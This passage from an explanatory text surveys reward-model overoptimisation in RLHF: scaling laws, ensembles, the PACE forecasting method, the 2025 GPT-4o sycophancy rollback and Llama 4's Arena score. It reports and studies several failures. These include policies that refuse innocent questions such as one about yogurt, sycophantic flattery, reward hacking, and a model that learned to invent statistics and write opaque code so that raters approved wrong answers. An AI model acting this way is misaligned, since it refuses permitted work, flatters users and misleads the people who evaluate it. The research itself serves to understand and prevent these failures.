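The law also implies that the budget K, which sets when to stop optimising, should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. The law doesn't give the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the constants in the proof are loose. Somebody training a model would still have to find the peak once, with a trusted judge, before using the law to predict how it moves as the dataset grows.

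To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. They repeated this on the same responses, replacing best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that solves the KL-penalised objective.

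√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with random label errors. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The gains therefore clearly flatten as M grows. The exact shape is less certain, because log M explained 99.0% in the same case and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels had errors. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

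Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of questions, and 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts might help much less.

The theory also assumes an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so optimising harder makes the gain level off but never fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that are confidently wrong about unusual responses. The newer law is therefore better suited to predicting the height of the peak than what happens beyond it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

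Dropping the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but the policy then contains an implicit reward. Taking logarithms in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows that a response's reward is the penalty weight times ln(π/π₀), plus a constant for each prompt. This implicit reward comes from the same limited comparisons, so it can be just as wrong about rare responses. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that performance rises and then falls in these methods too, as Aouad and colleagues note.

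### Asking several reward models

If a policy exploits the mistakes of one reward model, an obvious remedy is to train several and distrust any response on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a setting much like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

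Suppose four of the five proxies score one response 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score a second response 1.5. The first response ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first response's variance of 4 lowers its score from 2 to 0, while the second has no variance and stays at 1.5.

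The two cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling for up to 12,500 draws. Averaging the proxies' rewards was not enough when Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs, because one badly mistaken proxy can still raise the average. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. That drop fits the view that a KL penalty alone mostly acts like stopping training early.

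Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. Their proxies learned from human comparisons rather than from a gold model's labels, and they varied the random seed in two places. Some ensembles combined reward models built on the same pretrained language model. Others used language models the team had pretrained separately, which takes much more compute but produces more varied mistakes.

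The reward models' accuracies on ordinary test data differed by about a percentage point or less. But when two reward models with different pretraining picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

For Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n summary above one from the reference policy. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single proxy reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most with single proxies and least with separately pretrained ensembles.

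But ensembles did not correct mistakes that all their members shared. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in a list format, so people had shown no preference for lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. In each case every member of the ensemble rewarded the change, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are unlike any in that data.

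The judge has the same weakness, because the larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead judged the responses with PaLM 2, a general language model that had never seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse. A simulated judge trained on the same data as the proxy is likely to miss some overoptimisation.

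### The yogurt question

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found an especially clear case of reward model error. They trained policies to follow a stated mix of goals, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, with a separate reward model for each goal. They then rescored the policies' responses with reward models not used in training.

When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. The problem didn't arise with a second set of prompts that were harmful, where refusing was correct. The training reward model had probably learned that refusals are good from data in which they usually were, and then applied this to innocent questions too.

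Disagreement between two reward models shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Here it's easy to see which, because hardly anyone thinks a question about yogurt is dangerous. With a less obvious question, someone would have to collect human judgments to find out. An ensemble might not have helped if all its members had learned about refusals from the same comparisons.

Researchers are still looking for better remedies. To avoid the expense of training and maintaining several large reward models, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into a single one. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, argue that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so they update a small part of it at every training step, using the policy's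 internal activations. This improved win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points. However, the updates treat the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the winner and loser of a new comparison. Without new human judgments, it is hard to see how the updates could correct an error like the yogurt one, where the bad response already scores highly.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

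The gold model only approximates human judgment, sometimes poorly. Gao and colleagues show the responses that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws it chose the correct answer, a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws it chose a description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 draws it chose a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, so the experiment counted it as a better answer than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people really want and that their experiment doesn't capture this difference.

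A better gold model would presumably solve the riddle, but it would still give each response a single score. The labels in the 2022 experiment therefore behave like those of one perfectly consistent person. Later experiments added errors to make the labels more realistic. Coste and colleagues chose an error rate of 25% to imitate disagreement between human raters, and the noisy labels of Aouad and colleagues contradicted the gold scores 33.6% of the time. These rates are close to those of real raters, but the errors are random. No group of simulated raters consistently prefers short answers or dislikes a joke that others enjoy. The noise resembles ten people who each waver between two answers, rather than a group split six to four by firm preferences.

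All these experiments therefore measure only the estimation gap, not the aggregation gap. If a proxy matched the gold model's scores perfectly, the measured gap would be zero, no matter how many of the people whose choices trained the gold model disliked the winning answers.

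## Forecasting human approval from repeated ratings

Simulated judges are cheap enough to trace a whole optimisation curve, but they leave out human raters. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings instead, and saves money by not generating any optimised responses. Its method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), takes items that several people have already rated and calculates how the average rating would change if items with high proxy scores became more common. The result is a forecast of how much people would gain from gentle optimisation against the same proxy.

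### How the forecast works

PACE needs at least two human ratings of every item, such as a summary or a translation. In leave-one-rater-out evaluation, one rater's scores can serve as the proxy reward, and the mean of the other raters' scores is the gold reward. Including the proxy rater in the gold reward would create false agreement. In a panel of three, each rater's score makes up a third of the mean, so even someone who rated at random would seem to agree with it. If a reward model supplies the proxy scores, the gold reward can be the mean of all the human raters' scores.

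Every item starts with the same weight. Optimisation multiplies each weight by exp(t × proxy score) and rescales the weights to sum to one. The KL-penalised objective has the same solution, with t in place of 1/β, except that here the reweighting applies to a fixed list of items. As t grows, the KL divergence d from the equal weights rises. The gain is the change in the weighted mean of the gold ratings, and for small d Choi and colleagues proved that

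gain ≈ A√d + Bd

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula has the same shape, although their d was the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted their coefficients after optimising, whereas A and B come from ratings people gave beforehand.

Let Z be the proxy score, standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let J be the gold rating minus its mean. Then

A = √2 · E[JZ]

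B = E[JZ²] − ⅔ · E[JZ] · E[Z³]

A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold scores, times the standard deviation of the gold scores. On a graph of human ratings against proxy scores, A measures the slope and B mostly measures the bend. B tends to be negative when ratings level off at high proxy scores and positive when they climb faster there. The last term of B corrects for skew in the proxy scores, because the same optimisation pressure produces more KL divergence when there is a long tail of high scores.

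Both formulas come from series in s, which is t times the proxy's standard deviation. If we ignore higher powers of s, the gain is E[JZ]s + ½E[JZ²]s², and the divergence d is ½s² + ⅓E[Z³]s³. Solving the divergence equation for s gives √(2d) − ⅔E[Z³]d, and substituting that into the gain gives A and B.

### Equal correlation, different gains

Suppose people give five summaries ratings from 1 to 5. Proxy X gives the same ratings except that it swaps the two best summaries, and proxy Y swaps the two worst. The last two columns show each summary's weight after optimisation to d = 0.10.

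| Human rating | Proxy X | Proxy Y | Weight under X | Weight under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 9.4% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 34.6% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 25.0% | 34.6% |

Both proxies have a correlation of 0.9 with the human ratings, so A is 1.8 for both, but B is −0.3 for X and +0.3 for Y. The law predicts gains of 0.54 points for X and 0.60 for Y, and the weights in the table give 0.53 and 0.59. The difference grows with more optimisation. In the limit, optimising X puts all the weight on the summary rated 4 and optimising Y puts it all on the summary rated 5, so Y's gain over the starting average of 3 is twice X's.

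Ranking mistakes among the best items matter more because optimisation shifts weight towards those items. A correlation treats a swap between two of the best items the same as a swap between two of the worst. It can also be high across all items but low among the good ones, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Two real reward models show a milder version of this. With the coherence of news summaries as the gold, Skywork and ArmoRM have nearly the same A (0.260 and 0.262), but B is 0.009 for Skywork and −0.051 for ArmoRM. At d = 0.10 that amounts to only about 0.005 points on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals for the two values of B overlap.

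A model judge can also pass an agreement test even if, like proxy X, it makes its mistakes among the best answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person better matches the rest. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends this test to data in which different people rated different items, and often needs only about 100 items. A model that passes either test agrees with people about as well as another person would.

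Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its benchmark scores and performance under best-of-n. *R-Align* reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and performance after reinforcement learning. However, its reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation in accuracy to compare with performance. The correlation was 0.95 for a stricter score that also checks the reward model's reasoning.

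Razin and colleagues built a more extreme case by taking their simulated judge's own reward and shrinking the differences between responses' scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, yet it trained a worse policy than some less accurate ones. PACE would not reveal this problem, because it forecasts the gain at a given d, and a reward with small differences may not move the policy that far.

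### Forecasts on held-out items

To test the forecasts, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on a random 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating the split 50 times for each proxy.

The main dataset was *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which contains 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The other datasets were translations from the WMT machine-translation evaluations, which annotators scored by marking errors, and machine-written stories from OpenMEVA. In a further test, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores for the summaries.

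| Proxy and items | Average gain at d = 0.10 | Error using A only | Error using A and B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater, summaries | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 44% |
| Human rater, translations | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 | 35% |
| Human rater, stories | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 8% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 29% |

The datasets use different rating scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The forecasts with both coefficients had errors of 4% to 17% of the average gain. Adding B also reduced the error by 27.1% with an open reward model (Skywork) as the proxy and by 24.5% with an open judge model (Qwen2.5-32B).

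Agreement among raters predicted the gain poorly. Choi and colleagues tried predicting it from the spread of the gold and proxy scores alone, which would work if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise. With GPT-4o as the proxy, the error was 0.151, more than twice the error from predicting no gain. When they shuffled a human rater's scores among the summaries, the real gain vanished but this prediction barely changed.

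B is useful on average but unreliable in any one case. Including it improved the forecast in only 56% to 67% of individual splits, and between a quarter and a half of the 95% confidence intervals for B included zero. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the ratings, with a standard deviation equal to that of the experts' ratings or half that of the crowd workers'. Other ways of fitting a curve to the same ratings did about as well as PACE, which mainly adds a pair of numbers that are easy to interpret.

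The test is also easier than real use. The held-out summaries often covered the same articles, and came from the same models, as the calibration summaries. Reweighting the whole pool can raise the average by favouring articles that are easy to summarise, which a deployed model can't do because it has to answer whatever prompt it gets. The coefficients also don't transfer well to other tasks. On a standardised scale, coefficients from the summaries predicted the gain on stories with an error of 0.130, compared with 0.017 after calibration on some of the stories.

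Collecting new ratings takes fairly little work, though. If 300 items already have one rating each, adding a second rating to each requires 300 more judgments, and the same ratings can be used to test any number of proxies.

### Half the gain in real training

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the responses that the Skywork reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair, which gave 968 pairs. In place of the human judges, they used a different reward model that was not used in training.

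The researchers then took 32 responses from the original model to each of 200 new prompts and reweighted them by how much more likely training had made each one. The average divergence was 0.04 nats, and the gain was 0.021. Reweighting the same responses directly by their Skywork scores, to the same divergence, gave a gain of 0.042. PACE had forecast about 0.038, which was close to the gain from this ideal reweighting but nearly twice what training achieved.

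Including B brought the forecast slightly closer to the trained policy's gain, but partly by luck. B was negative, so it lowered a forecast that was too high for a different reason: training fell short of the ideal. The experiment also used no human ratings and no new responses from the trained model.

This kind of shortfall may be common. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward a policy can reach at each KL divergence, then compared it with what different methods achieved on safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-n came close to the limit, but the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short, so a PACE forecast is probably optimistic for a trained policy.

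### How little optimisation 0.10 nats is

Choi and colleagues stopped checking most of their forecasts at d = 0.10, where the average proxy score has risen by only about 0.45 standard deviations. Choosing the better of two responses already reaches 0.19 nats when ties are rare. Across 191 proxies and values of n from 2 to 64, only 4 of 2,101 best-of-n results stayed within the 0.10 limit. All four were best-of-2 results where at least 85% of the summaries shared the top proxy score, so choosing between two often changed nothing. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies for Reddit summaries reached more than 100 times that limit.

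A negative B doesn't show where approval will peak. For proxy X in the invented example, the law predicts a peak at (A/2B)², or 9 nats, but five equally weighted summaries can't produce a divergence above ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Calculated exactly, the gain peaks at 1.11 points, at about 0.96 nats, and then falls back to 1. PACE therefore can't predict the decline under strong optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Even simple reweighting can cause a severe decline. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), reweighting answers with t = 4 against an uncorrected model judge raised the error rate from about 4% to more than 40%.

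Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that has no such limit. In the notation used here, the gain in gold reward is exactly

Cov( J, exp(t × proxy) / E[exp(t × proxy)] )

with the covariance taken over responses from the original model. PACE keeps the first two terms of this expression's series. The exact version works for any t in principle, but at high t the answer depends on the few items with the highest scores. Best-of-100 concentrates its weight so heavily that a pool of 1,600 summaries is worth only about 32, and a few odd ratings among those could decide the forecast. More ratings of ordinary summaries wouldn't help much with PPO, because they wouldn't include anything like the "pls halp" template.

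### Experts, crowd workers and their average

The gold score in all the human tests is a mean over raters, which can hide large disagreements between them. One SummEval summary, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. Fabbri and colleagues report that experts rated its relevance 2.3 on average, while crowd workers rated it 4.4. The mean of all eight raters, 3.6, does not represent either group's judgment.

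The two groups also disagree more generally. For ratings of how consistent a summary is with its article, Choi and colleagues calculated the share of variation that comes from differences between summaries that raters agree on, after adjusting for some raters being stricter than others. It was 90% among experts and 50% among crowd workers, but only 28% when they pooled all eight raters. They still used the pooled mean as the gold standard when they compared Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model could therefore predict that mean well and still be poor at predicting what either group wants.

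For a fixed proxy, A and B are both linear in the gold ratings, so a panel's coefficients are the averages of its members' coefficients. Suppose A is 1 for six of a panel's ten members and −0.5 for the other four, and B is zero for everyone. The panel's A is 0.4, so the forecast at d = 0.10 is a gain of 0.13 points. That forecast is correct for the average, but six people gain 0.32 points and four lose 0.16. Calculating the coefficients separately for each person would reveal these differences, provided that each person had rated enough of the same items. Choi and colleagues report forecasts only for panel means.

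## Chatbots tuned to mass user approval: GPT-4o and Llama 4 in 2025

Paid raters are slow and expensive, but a company with a popular chatbot can also learn from its users' reactions. In April 2025, two companies had problems with models that did well in user votes. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered people too much. Meta advertised a high public leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it had released.

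### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times. The flattering version reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

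OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it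 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the reference policy gives a frank answer and a flattering one equally often, the combined reward favours the frank one by 0.3 points, and β is 0.1. Optimisation then makes the frank answer 20 times as common as the flattering one. Now suppose each of three changes cuts the frank answer's lead by 0.15 points. With any one change, the frank answer is still 4.5 times as common, so that change looks fine when tested alone. With all three, the flattering answer is 4.5 times as common as the frank one.

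### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the new model.

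OpenAI also has in-house experts talk to each new model at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, although nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good metrics. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

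The A/B tests used new answers and ordinary users, which made them a good held-out check in one sense. Their obvious weakness was that one of their measures, the thumbs rating, was the same kind of reaction that the update had just started to reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training will produce more flattery, which will register as an improvement in the tests. Eisenstein and colleagues had seen a similar problem with simulated judges, where some of the overoptimisation did not show up if the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model.

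OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions, and planned an optional early-testing phase for interested users. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities.

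### Second place and thirty-second place

On Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers. The site ranks models by these votes. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its new models on 5 April, reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version ranked second. LMArena later tested the version that Meta had released to the public, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

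The drop of 30 places is less dramatic than it sounds because many models had similar scores. Arena scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. A slight advantage in style can therefore move a model ahead of many rivals. The Decoder also pointed out that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic, so a low Arena rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad.

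LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard and updated its policies.

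Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement called the version experimental, and a news report in the AI Incident Database says Meta's fine print described it as "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Even heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the Arena's rules at the time didn't specifically forbid customised models.

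LMArena also publishes a ranking with "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. In that ranking, the experimental version of Llama 4 fell only from second place to fifth. If the adjustment works well, those features explain a fairly small part of its advantage over the released version. The rest could come from a cheerful tone that the adjustment misses or from better answers. Meta's announcement describes how the company trained Llama 4 in general but doesn't explain what it changed in the experimental version.

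Selection may also have raised Llama 4's Arena score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. At the time, a few companies could test many versions and withhold the scores they didn't like. Selecting the best-scoring version in this way is best-of-n sampling applied to entire models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only through independent, normally distributed error, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

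*The Leaderboard Illusion* also provides evidence that developers can train models to suit Arena voters' preferences. Training on extra Arena data produced relative gains of up to 112% on test questions drawn from the Arena. The paper describes this as overfitting to the Arena rather than an improvement in general quality.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Training can produce a lot of flattery even when raters only slightly prefer it. If two answers are equally common at first and 55% of raters prefer the more agreeable one, the exponential reweighting of the KL-penalised objective raises that answer's share to 88% when β is 0.1. Other traits can grow in the same way, as length did in OpenAI's Reddit summaries and cheerfulness did in the chatbot that Han and colleagues rewarded for heart reactions.

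Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising against a reward model increases sycophancy, which they defined narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. For a given prompt, light optimisation makes endorsement more common if the reward model scores answers that endorse the belief higher on average than answers that correct it.

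Whether optimisation makes endorsing answers more common depends on more than how often raters choose them. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average score of endorsing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds of an endorsing answer beating a correcting one. Suppose the endorsing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so light optimisation would make them rarer. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on averages, so the effect can also reverse as training continues.

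The effect is smaller when the reference policy can already answer correctly and rarely endorses the mistake. With the same reward difference as in the 55% example, a policy that endorses a false belief half the time ends up endorsing it 88% of the time, while one that starts at 1% ends up at about 7%.

People may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias from shared beliefs is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but it would apply to both incidents, since ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the Arena's votes come from the people who asked the questions. OpenAI's raters in 2020, by contrast, judged summaries of strangers' posts, not responses to their own beliefs.

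To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team used factual questions with a user's mistaken guess attached. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and added "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Results were similar across the three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

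The team then ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model. Drawing more samples made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and less common on the others. In a separate comparison across all prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

The figure of 30–40% may be somewhat off, because the researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions. An instruction to support the user could also produce a warmer and more confident style, which reward models might score higher regardless of content. The reward models still scored truthful answers higher on most prompts. Whether optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic overall depends on what its users ask and how large the score differences are.

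One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. But applying it requires a way to detect endorsement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its errors too.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the raw pretrained model to the finished chatbot. The models answered multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the question came with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

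Every pretrained model leaned towards a suggested answer, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly changed how strong this tendency was. This fits a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions they had been least sure about, and still abandoned between 6% and 52% on the fifth they had been most sure about.

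This weakness had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate good answers before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised version gave in most and preference training reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage. Supervised training may still pass on the effects of earlier preference training, since developers often take the answers to imitate from existing chatbots. Yao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers and a single objection, so results may differ in longer conversations.

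Preference training can also transmit sycophancy through data that looks harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) trained models on pairs in which the preferred answer came from one language model and the rejected answer from another. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though the pairs seemed neutral. Training on a subset chosen to maximise sycophancy had little more effect than training on a random one. This suggests that the signal was spread across the whole dataset, so deleting a few flattering examples would probably not remove it.

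### Raters who approved wrong answers

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it, but an earlier experiment found that optimisation can also produce errors that careful raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could check whether the answers raters approved were right.

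In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated what raters did in a pilot study, and the test results matched the raters' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched each other.

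The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
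|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are comparable. In the second row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

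The trained model became better at defending wrong answers. It invented more convincing statistics, chose quotations that supported its answer and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and faulty programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The rater's own tests found a fault only in the original model's program.

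The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters making more errors after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model gave more correct answers and its mistakes misled people far less often. The flaw therefore seems to lie in the reward, although both models were small by current standards and a rater with unlimited time might have caught many of the errors.

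### Quick votes and considered judgments

In the 2020 summarisation experiment, overoptimised summaries looked bad to raters and approval fell, whereas in these later cases approval rose. If the gold reward is a quick vote by the person who asked the question, the GPT-4o update passed its test and the experimental Maverick nearly topped the leaderboard. The failure appears only if the gold reward is a more careful judgment, such as that of OpenAI's expert testers or a reader with time to check the whole passage. Plotting quick votes against optimisation would not have revealed it, and collecting more of these votes would only have measured the same preferences more precisely.

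The evidence for such a mismatch is stronger for GPT-4o than for Llama 4. Some testers reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than its Arena rank implied, but most of them were using the released version, not the one ranked on Arena. Nobody seems to have asked experts to compare the two versions on the same prompts. Even for GPT-4o, the experts' doubts were vague until after the launch.

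The role of disagreement between users is less clear. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", and that a single default couldn't suit them all. This suggests that an aggregation gap may well have contributed to the problem, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no figures on how individual users reacted.

Totals can't show whether some users hated the flattery from the start or nearly everyone enjoyed it at first and grew tired of it within a week. The Arena's ranking has the same limitation, because it combines votes from different people on different prompts into one score per model.

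Letting users choose the chatbot's personality, as OpenAI proposed, would help people whose tastes differ from the majority's, but it would do little for someone who enjoys being flattered today and later regrets a decision that the flattery encouraged.

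## A 60–40 split under a perfectly accurate reward

In the earlier example of ten raters, six always chose answer A and four always chose B, so an accurate reward model, with zero estimation gap, scored A about 0.41 points higher. How often a trained policy gives each answer depends on how strongly training pushes it towards the higher score.

### From 60% of people to 98% of answers

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. With plenty of comparisons, the average Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

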